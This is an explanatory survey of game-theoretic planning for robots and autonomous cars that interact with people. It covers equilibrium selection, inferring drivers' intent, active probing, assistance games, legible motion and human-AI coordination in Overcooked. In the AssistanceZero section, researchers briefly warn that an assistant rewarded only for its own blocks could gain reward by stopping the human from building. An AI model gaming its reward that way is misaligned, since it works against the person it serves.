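| B first | A first | Both wait | 0, 0 |

In the last two rows, each car plays its part in an equilibrium, but the two cars follow different equilibria. If each car's designer chose an equilibrium by coin toss, the average reward would be −10.75. A planner that computes a Nash equilibrium still needs a way to choose one when there are several.

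Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) observed these outcomes with one-tenth-scale cars in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*. The cars collided when both used a leader's program and stopped when both used a follower's. Two cars with Nash controllers also stopped and stayed there if they started equally far from the junction, but starting one 20 centimetres closer was enough to determine which went first. Mutual waiting isn't an equilibrium in the table above, but these controllers planned only 1.5 seconds ahead, and standing still that long probably reduces a car's utility only slightly.

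Kataria and colleagues report that the cars resolved the leader-leader conflict safely in simulation, and they blame sensing errors for the crash on hardware. But the simulated cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, and physical cars would have collided at that distance. The simulation may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than they suggest.

### Which equilibrium is the other driver heading for?

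An engineer can sometimes rule out an equilibrium because it is worse for everybody than another one. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) does this for robot arms in a shared workspace, where several equilibria are common. Ruling out equilibria this way doesn't help at the junction, because each pure equilibrium there is the best one for somebody.

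The robot can also watch what the person does. In an example from *MultiNash-PF* (2024), a robot and a person exchange places and can pass each other on the left or the right. The robot computes both equilibria and compares the person's path with each. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters and Tomlin, 2020) reports simulations of people and a robot navigating together. Inferring the people's equilibrium made the robot's predictions more accurate, and adopting that equilibrium also raised everyone's utility.

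If the person at the junction waits with probability p, going is worth 5p − 50(1 − p) to the robot and waiting is worth 2(1 − p), so going is better only when p is above 91.2%. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person slow down, which is five times as likely if the person intends to wait. That raises p to 83%, which isn't enough. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 96%, and the robot goes. But the person may have slowed down only to see what the robot would do. If both slow down to look, each may think the other is giving way, and both may then set off.

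People seem to decide who goes first partly by position. In the human merging data used by *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), a car was more likely to go first the further ahead it was projected to be at the merge point. For the same projected lead, the faster car was less likely to go first, possibly because it had started further back. Patterns like these would give a robot a better initial estimate of who will go first than assuming a 50% chance. Simulated drivers may not show the same patterns. Two large language models acting as drivers reproduced the effect of projected lead but not that of speed.

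In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, the robot infers whether the other driver is leading or following. A follower chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, and a leader assumes the other driver will do that. The robot predicts where the person's car would be under each role, compares both predictions with what it sees, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The modelled person also watches the robot and tends to take the opposite role, so the robot can try to turn a leader into a follower by driving like a leader.

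A simulated person who started as the leader always reached the junction first without this planner, but with it the outcome depended on the robot's estimate of how likely the person was to switch roles. The simulated person in these runs always switched when the robot seemed to be leading.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the person switches | Robot arrives first (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
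| 100% | 87.8% |
| 98% | 78.9% |
| 95% | 0% |

The sudden drop comes from a safety rule that allowed at most a 2% predicted chance of getting too close. With an estimate of 95%, the robot predicted a 5% chance that the person wouldn't give way, which was over the limit, so it didn't try to go first. Overestimating the person's flexibility affected the outcome less. When the robot assumed 100% and the true figure was 30%, it still arrived first in 78.1% of runs, and no run broke the safety rule. But these simulated people followed the planner's own model of roles, and a real driver might not accept either role.

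A robot can also put off choosing between equilibria. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) describes a robot that plans for several possible intentions at once and blends the plans according to how likely it thinks each intention is. A second layer deals with stalemates, such as two warehouse robots that keep giving way to each other. If a situation keeps recurring, this layer makes the robot eventually take an action that gets it closer to its goal. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how others behave, for example that another robot leaves a room when asked, and people may not behave as assumed.

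### How do real drivers reason?

Whether any of this suits human traffic depends on how drivers think about one another. Besides Nash and leader-follower models, researchers use models of limited-depth reasoning, often called *level-k*. A level-0 driver doesn't reason about anyone else's aims, a level-1 driver best-responds to level-0 drivers, and so on. The models disagree even about the simple junction:

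| Model | Prediction at the junction |
|---|---|
| Nash, pure equilibria | One car goes first, but the model doesn't say which |
| Leader-follower | The leader goes first |
| Level 0, assumes the worst | Waits |
| Level 0, hopes for the best | Goes |
| Level 1, expects a level-0 driver who assumes the worst | Goes |

Limited-depth models avoid the selection problem because they start from a fixed assumption about the other driver, but that assumption may be wrong. For example, two level-1 drivers who each mistake the other for a cautious level-0 driver will both go.

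*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 such models with drone recordings of a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. The data covered 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, and the analysis focused on cars turning left or right. In each model, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a path. The models fell into three families, which assumed level-0 drivers, a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, or drivers who play a pure Nash equilibrium with random errors that are rarer the more they reduce the driver's utility.

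The Nash family did best overall. Two of its versions had the best scores on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters. Most of the family also predicted unseen decisions better than the other models. The exception was the version in which drivers imagine only one path for each of the other vehicles, which predicted worse than all the other models. A planner without time to consider several paths would do better with a level-0 or level-1 model.

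The driving situation mattered more than the choice of model. Sarkar and Czarnecki estimated each model's precision, which works like β and is higher when drivers stay closer to the model's solution. In one of the two best-fitting Nash models, precision averaged 385.9 for cars in the middle of a right turn and 27.7 for cars preparing to turn left. For aggressive driving, a level-0 model that assumes the best outcome had the highest average precision.

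The Nash models measure a driver's error from the nearest equilibrium, so when there are several equilibria, the models can fit well without predicting which one drivers will choose. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the weights on progress, safe distances and pedestrians by hand, and a sound model of reasoning could fit badly if those weights were wrong.

Schwarting and colleagues tried to improve the rewards instead. They used *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. An angle φ combines the two:

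driver's utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic, at 45° prosocial and at 90° purely altruistic, while at −45° the driver is competitive and wants to gain more than the other party. If an oncoming driver would lose 1 by slowing down to let a robot turn, and the robot would gain 3, the driver slows when 3 sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which means an angle above about 18°. A prosocial driver therefore lets the robot turn, while an egoistic driver keeps going.

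The researchers estimated this angle from how people drove in 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. They compared their predictions with those of a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Mean squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Nash equilibrium, egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Nash equilibrium, best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
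| Nash equilibrium, angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The Nash equilibrium alone reduced the error by about 5%, so most of the 25% improvement came from the angle. These are squared errors, so a 25% improvement means the typical error in distance fell by about 13%. Some of the gain may come simply from having a number to adjust for each driver, which the baseline lacked.

The angle also seems to describe a driver's current manoeuvre more than their personality. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five seconds when dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again after the other car had moved in. A robot looking for a gap can still use the angle, but it doesn't show that the driver is generous.

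Neither study shows which model fits drivers best. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared Nash with limited-depth reasoning but not with a leader-follower model, and Schwarting and colleagues compared Nash only with a model without interaction. The best-supported choice for now is a noisy Nash model that allows for several paths, with its precision adjusted to the situation.

### Solving the game in time

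A car also has to solve its game before the traffic has moved on. Many solvers write down the conditions for each agent's plan to be the best reply to the others, then improve all the plans together by Newton's method. If e measures how far the current plans are from meeting those conditions, each improvement Δz solves

(S + A) Δz = −e

The matrix S + A describes how each agent's conditions change when anyone's plan changes. S is its symmetric part, which behaves as if everyone were improving one shared objective, and A contains the conflict between them. Solving for both at once becomes slow as agents are added. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, therefore solve with S alone and correct for A in repeated rounds:

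S Δz_new = −e − A Δz_old

S stays the same from round to round, so the computer does the most demanding computation only once. The method converges if the shared part outweighs the conflict, and each round multiplies the remaining error by γ. In a simulated six-car merge, γ averaged 0.000000043, so one round was almost enough. In a race, γ was about 5,000 times larger but still tiny. These figures depend on the rewards the researchers gave the cars, and real drivers' interests may conflict more.

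On a track with eight miniature race cars, the solver consistently found a solution in under 200 milliseconds. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports typical times under 130 milliseconds for four cars. In both experiments, the planner computed paths for all the cars and passed them to each car's controller. The paths all came from the same equilibrium, so the junction problem couldn't arise, but it would return if a person drove one of the cars.

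Speed also depends on how many options the solver has to choose from. Kataria and colleagues' controllers chose from a short list of accelerations and never took more than 0.76 milliseconds. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives each of two agents 160 strategies and finds an equilibrium in under 50 milliseconds by sampling the combinations at random.

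A plan that a solver finds quickly may not be an equilibrium. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) warn in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* that solvers that look only for points where the slopes are zero can stop at the wrong kind of point. At a merge, for example, this could be the worst of the plans between braking and accelerating past. Their solver adds a correction based on curvature, which makes a true equilibrium more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

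The game grows quickly as road users are added. If each can either go or yield, N road users have 2^N combinations of actions, which is about 67 million at a junction with 26. Engineers often have the robot play a separate two-player game with each neighbour and then take the most cautious of the resulting actions. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, show why this can delay the robot. Suppose a car with priority over the robot is waiting for a pedestrian. In the two-player game the robot yields to the car, even though the car is stopped, whereas in a three-player game that includes the pedestrian the robot goes.

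To choose the players, their method starts with the road users who cross the robot's path, then adds those who cross those road users' paths, and continues for as long as the computer can solve the game fast enough. It also treats people walking in parallel as one player. In the 26-player example, this leaves four players and 16 combinations. In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, the robot decided in under 10 milliseconds. However, the method assumes that everyone's future path is known and that the only open question is whether they go or yield. If the pedestrian stops and waves the waiting car through, the robot has to detect this in time and solve the game again.

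## What must the robot and the person learn about each other?

A planner that treats driving as a game needs a reward function for the person, and people's rewards differ. One driver brakes for a merging car, another speeds up, and a third is looking at a phone. The robot has to estimate θ_H, which represents these differences, from what the person does, often within a few seconds.

The robot starts with a belief b(θ_H), which gives a probability to each possible value of θ_H. Each time the person acts, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

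b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) × P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H)

The symbol ∝ means the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. The last factor is the probability that a person with those parameters would have done what this person did, and it usually comes from the noisily rational model. An action is evidence about θ_H only if people with different parameters would take it with different probabilities. Those probabilities also depend on u_R, so the robot's behaviour affects how much it can learn.

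### Two nudges before a merge

In the merging example, merging in front of an attentive driver was worth 4.8, merging in front of a distracted one was worth −10.1, and waiting was worth 4. Suppose the two kinds of driver are equally likely. Both kinds hold their speed while the car stays in the middle of its lane, so the car could watch for a minute and its estimate that the driver is attentive would still be 50%.

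Now let the car nudge gently towards the next lane. Say this makes an attentive driver brake with probability 0.9 and a distracted driver with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

| What the driver has done | Probability of "attentive" | Merging is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | −2.6 | Wait |
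| Ignored one nudge | 0.11 | −8.4 | Wait |
| Braked once | 0.82 | 2.1 | Wait |
| Braked twice | 0.95 | 4.1 | Merge |
| Braked three times | 0.99 | 4.6 | Merge |

One nudge can't change the car's decision, because waiting is still better whichever way the driver responds. A planner that looked only one nudge ahead would calculate no benefit from nudging. Two nudges raise the car's expected utility by only 0.04, because merging is barely better than waiting even if the driver brakes both times. Three raise it by 0.23, more than half of the 0.4 the car would gain from knowing for certain which type of driver it faced. These figures leave out the time the nudges take and the annoyance they cause.

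The table also assumes that each response gives new evidence about the driver. If a distracted driver who braked once were certain to brake again, two braking responses would leave the probability of "attentive" at 0.80, and the car should still wait.

### Actions chosen for what they reveal

A planner that solved the whole POMDP would find the three-nudge plan by itself, but this takes far too long for a car with continuous steering and acceleration. Earlier robots mostly took a shortcut, estimating θ_H from whatever the person happened to do and planning with the current estimate. Such a robot never nudges in order to find something out. Sadigh restores the incentive by adding a bonus to the car's reward:

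r_R(x, u_R, u_H) + λ [H(b) − H(b′)]

H is the *entropy* of a belief, −Σ b(θ) log b(θ), which measures how uncertain the belief is. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 bit when the two drivers are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. In the example, one nudge reduces the entropy by 0.40 bits on average, while staying in the lane does not reduce it, so the car now has a reason to make the first nudge.

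The weight λ sets how much reward the car will give up for information. If λ is 1, the car will give up as much as 0.40 in reward for a single nudge, which is about what it would gain from complete certainty. Sadigh chose λ by experiment and claims only that the method improves the car's estimate of the driver, not that it comes closer to solving the POMDP.

The car in Sadigh's tests considered two kinds of driver, attentive and distracted. The attentive driver had reward weights learned from recorded driving, and the distracted driver had the same weights except for a lower weight on avoiding collisions. For each candidate plan, the car predicted each driver's response and favoured plans that would make the responses differ. The resulting behaviours were nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching forward at a junction.

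Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator, concentrating on the road in some runs and playing a phone game in others. Each person encountered the car both with and without the bonus. Averaged over both versions, the car assigned "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when people were concentrating and 0.34 when they were playing. The car with the bonus was more accurate in both cases (p < 0.0001). It also adjusted its behavior, moving back into its own lane when the driver was distracted and backing up at the junction to let the driver through.

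That is good evidence that probing separates drivers who are watching from drivers who aren't. But eight people is a small sample, and the phone game put them clearly into one of the two categories in the car's model. The study measured the car's beliefs, so it doesn't show that the car arrived sooner. Sadigh reports that the car's basic reward, for safety and progress, sometimes led it dangerously close to the other car and into collisions. This is a serious problem because the car probes drivers who may not be looking.

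A robot that only watches a person can become confident of something false about them. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) used a car-following formula to simulate a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was behind an autonomous car doing 20. After 50 seconds of watching, the autonomous car estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, mistaking its own effect on the driver's speed for the driver's preference. When it alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing, its estimate was 23.56. To probe, it chose the actions it expected to change its current belief the most.

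### Salt or sugar?

An action can be informative and still waste time. Suppose a robot is helping someone cook and doesn't know what they are making. It could fetch an onion and see how they react, but if they are making a smoothie, one of them has to put the onion away.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* proposes steering the person towards a *critical decision point*, a state where people with different goals would act differently next. In one example, the robot thinks the person is making either a parfait or oatmeal. It fetches a spoon, which helps in either case because both recipes need one. That completes the steps the recipes share, so the person must next fetch either sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal, and the robot learns the recipe from that choice.

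The robot chooses its action by looking ahead through alternating robot and human moves. It scores each possible future on how compatible the actions are with many recipes and on how much the person's actions would change the robot's belief. The researchers tested this in simulation, with the person and the robot taking turns, on 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps per meal |
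|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh's method | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating its belief without seeking information | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain often committed to very specific actions too early. The robot that ignored the history combined actions that no single recipe needed, such as fetching both a glass and a mixing spoon.

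The simulated cook always followed one of the 30 recipes and never changed their mind, and the robot's goal predictor had learned from 300,000 valid sequences for the same recipes. The goals of a real cook who improvises would be harder to predict. In two trials with a physical robot, the method needed one and three extra steps while the alternatives needed seven to ten, but one of the researchers played the cook.

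The same idea works when the person doesn't want to be understood. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot shows itself so that the hider swerves away, then drops out of sight near a place where the possible escape routes divide. Thinking the danger has passed, the hider returns to the original route, which reveals it to the robot. When a researcher steered the hider, the robot took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing took 24 steps longer.

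### When the robot's reward is the person's own

The merging car uses what it learns about θ_H to pursue its own goal. A household robot is supposed to pursue its owner's goal, so θ_H is part of the robot's goal too. This is an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines with a shared reward, r(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H), and a θ_H that only the person knows. The robot shouldn't simply copy the person's desires. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make it for them, not to want coffee itself.

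Assistance games add another way for a robot's reward to depend on a person. The robot may know exactly what has happened but not how good it is, whereas the merging car always had a known reward function.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can be a poor way to behave in front of a robot that is learning. In their example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

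Let θ be 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more than the other item. An expert makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of 0.25 as its estimate, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each item instead, they earn only 1, but the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

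| Person makes | Person's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot. Making one of each yields a total of 51 for any θ, and making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being the best choice when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

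The shared reward therefore gives people a reason to teach, without a separate term for teaching. Dragan compares this to a gymnastics coach, who demonstrates a move differently from how they would perform it at the Olympics. The driver behind the merging car has no such reason to teach. An attentive driver who doesn't want a car in front may do better to ignore the nudge and appear distracted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches a demonstrator move around a grid, then takes over from a random position. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations (p < 0.0001). It learned most when it expected the demonstrator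 to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many rewards that would lead to the same path. A formula generated the teaching demonstrations, so the experiment shows that teaching would help a robot but doesn't measure how often people teach this way.

### What does one action mean?

If the robot in the office sees two staples, what should it conclude? That depends on when this person would have made something else.

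| How the person chooses | What two staples imply | Robot's average estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| As an expert | θ is below 0.5 | 0.25 |
| As a teacher | θ is below 0.446 | 0.22 |
| One of each whenever θ is between ⅓ and ⅔ | θ is below 0.333 | 0.17 |

The staples are the same in every row, so the robot needs the person's whole policy to interpret them. Similarly, the merging car can learn from braking only because it has an estimate of how often a distracted driver would brake.

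Lazarski and Fisac show how much can depend on this with a block-building example. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person places a block, then the robot does.

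Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only b = 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes an expert working alone reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. Its new belief in the first shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b) = 0.4

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the second shape and built that. Whenever b starts below a third, nothing the person can do at this point will get them the first shape. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, since 0.4 is already the value for a perfectly rational person.

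The solution is for both sides to think one step further. The person considers how that naive robot would respond to each placement. If the naive robot follows the noisily rational formula with β at 1, the placements have these values to the person:

| Person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Two at the side | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| One at the side, one on top | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that removes all doubt about which shape they want. A block at the side therefore indicates the first shape. A robot that expects people to reason this way goes from a probability of 0.25 to certainty after one block. Nobody loses anything, because all the blocks were needed anyway.

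Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signalling action and the person gives up nothing by signalling. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 8 combinations here. This is much less work than planning through every belief the robot might come to hold. But the condition is demanding, and the paperclip example doesn't meet it because the paperclip maker had to give up 0.02 to signal.

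The robot can be certain only if the person is also perfectly rational. If the person chooses between the values in the table with β at 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief only to about 0.40, no better than before. With β at 2, it reaches 0.55, which is just enough for the robot to build the right shape. Lazarski and Fisac's tests were calculations without human participants, so they don't show whether people reason this far when they pick up a block.

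### A house with too many possible designs

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person who can see the plan of a house starts to build it, and a software assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks that someone still has to place or remove.

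Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Early in training, almost any block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do nearly nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant could increase its reward by stopping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Such a search requires estimates of what each move will lead to and how good the result will be, and in this game both depend on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then uses those predictions in its search. With the same simulated person,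 the best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

The simulated person had to be realistic as well. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player. Models that only maximised reward predicted these people's actions badly and built much faster than the people did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted well and built at about a human pace. They then trained the assistant to work with it.

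| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people built the same house with each assistant, in random order, and rated each one's helpfulness out of 5. The imitating assistant scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

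This is the best evidence so far that a robot can act on uncertainty about a person's goal in a task of realistic size. However, it solves only the robot's half of the game. The person's policy was fixed before training, so the assistant can recognise teaching only as far as the model learned it from those five people. Guessing is also much safer in a video game, where removing a wrongly placed block takes one action, than in a kitchen or on a road.

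### What the person learns about the robot

People have to guess at the robot's intentions too. The best-response planner avoided this problem by assuming that the driver already knew the car's plan. Dragan replaces that assumption with the same kind of inference that the robot makes about people, where θ_R stands for whatever the person doesn't know about the robot, such as its goal:

b′_H(θ_R) ∝ b_H(θ_R) × P(u_R | x, θ_R)

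Here b_H is the person's belief about the robot's goal, and the last factor is the probability the person assigns to this movement if the robot has that goal. A robot with this model can choose movements that lead the person to infer its goal correctly.

Roboticists distinguish two qualities of motion that sound alike. Motion is *predictable* if it is what an observer would expect when they already know the goal, which usually means the shortest path. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard measure, for a movement of duration T towards the true goal g*:

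Legibility = ∫₀ᵀ P(g* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

This is the weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal during the movement. The function f(t) gives more weight to the early part, when knowing the goal is most useful.

The two qualities can conflict. For example, suppose two bottles stand 40 centimetres apart, and a robot hand starts 60 centimetres back from the midpoint between them and reaches for the one on the right. In this example, the observer uses the noisily rational model, and each extra centimetre of path counts as a penalty of 0.1.

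| Path to the right-hand bottle | Total length | Observer's probability for the right-hand bottle, after the hand has moved 20 cm forward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 63.2 cm | 0.64 |
| Swings out to the right first | 65.8 cm | 0.80 |

By moving an extra 2.6 centimetres, the robot makes its goal considerably clearer. Dragan reports that people inferred an arm's goal faster when it exaggerated its movement like this. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other research finding that legible motion can also increase people's comfort and trust. If the observer already knows which bottle the robot is reaching for, though, the exaggeration only makes the movement longer and slightly odd.

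In tasks with several steps, people may need to know the order of the robot's actions as well as its goal. Dragan also describes plans that are *t-predictable*, meaning that after seeing the first t actions, a person can confidently guess the rest. A robot with several places to visit might start with one that is a little out of the way, because that leaves only one sensible order for the rest. In her group's studies, people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

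On the road, legible motion could make the best-response model more accurate, since a driver can respond to a plan only after working out what it is. But legibility can conflict with probing. A nudge is informative because an attentive driver takes it for the start of a merge, even though the car hasn't yet decided to merge. The most informative movement may therefore mislead the driver about the car's plan.

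What the robot should make clear depends on the situation. A person who meets a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on, and its final destination may not matter to them. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal one or the other, and reports that the benefit depends on which intention the motion conveys and whether the person is distracted. Distraction limits the benefit because a robot can't communicate by moving if the person isn't watching it.

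When a person and a robot steer the same machine, each has to make inferences about the other. The robot infers the person's goal from how they steer and starts to help, but the person can't tell whether it has guessed correctly, so they tend to keep steering. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, even if that takes it slightly off the direct path at first. People could then see when it was right and let it take over sooner, which reduced their effort by 27%. The reduction in simulation was 47%, so the model of the user overestimated the benefit.

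## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

A robot picks the plan that looks best under its model of the person, but the utility it gets depends on how the real person behaves. If the merging car models a distracted driver as attentive, it calculates an expected utility of 4.8 for merging and goes ahead. The true expected utility is −10.1, which is 14.1 lower than the 4 it would get by waiting. The opposite mistake loses only 0.8, because a car that models an attentive driver as distracted waits and gets 4 instead of 4.8.

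Much smaller errors can also change the decision. Merging is worth 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the driver brakes, and for the attentive driver p is less than one percentage point above the level at which merging becomes the better choice.

Planning also favours the actions whose value the model overestimates most. Suppose the car can choose among five gaps, and every driver would brake with probability 0.93, which gives merging an expected utility of 2.3. The model is right on average, but each estimate of that probability is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.96, independently of the others. At least one of the five estimates will be 0.96 in 97% of cases, and the car will merge there, overestimating the expected utility as 5.6. With only one gap, it would overestimate the utility half the time.

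### Two cooks who have never met

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a wrong human model lowers a team's score in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that pose different difficulties. In one, the chefs keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make a soup alone.

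They compared three main kinds of agent:

- The *self-play* agent learned by cooking with a copy of itself.
- The *population* agent learned in a group of three, each cooking with the others.
- The *human-model* agent learned by cooking with a program that imitated people.

To imitate a human player, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next action. The imitation's policy never changes, so they could treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary single-agent learning. They trained a second imitation on the other half of the recordings to stand in for an unfamiliar person.

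The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with the stand-in. They struggled even to match an agent that copied human play. The human-model agent did better than both.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The human-model agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Many participants spent their games testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. The researchers excluded 41 games for this and other reasons, and the result depends partly on those exclusions.

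| Human-model agent compared with | Uncooperative games excluded | Uncooperative games included |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Better, p = 0.01 | Better, p = 0.06 |
| Population agent | Better, p < 0.01 | Better, p < 0.01 |

Agents trained against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go, but the same training works badly when an agent has to cooperate with a person in a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch where a perfect partner would bring the team 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

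Agents that learn together also settle on habits that strangers don't share. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents relied on everyone moving in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-model agent could lead or follow. People gradually learned to work around the agents that didn't adapt, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

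A poor human model can also make the robot perform much worse. One planner searched for the best response to the imitation's predicted moves. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it planned with one imitation and cooked with the other, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or no reward. Both programs in this test chose their actions without randomness, so nothing broke the loop.

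### Learning to cooperate without recordings of people

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because habits that suit only one layout would stop working. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but it scored higher with people than agents trained with a varied population of partners in a single kitchen. People also rated it a better partner than all the alternatives.

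Varying the kitchen doesn't remove every private habit. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a simpler game where two agents must meet at the same goal. With a new partner and new goal locations, an agent trained like Jha and colleagues' scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners. To provide those varied partners, they first trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learned to cook with all of them while also learning to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

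In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with this agent and one with each of five others. It earned the highest average score, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two kitchens used in the study, whereas four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. It also adjusted to its partner's skill, putting its onion in the nearest pot with a capable partner and in the fullest pot with a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

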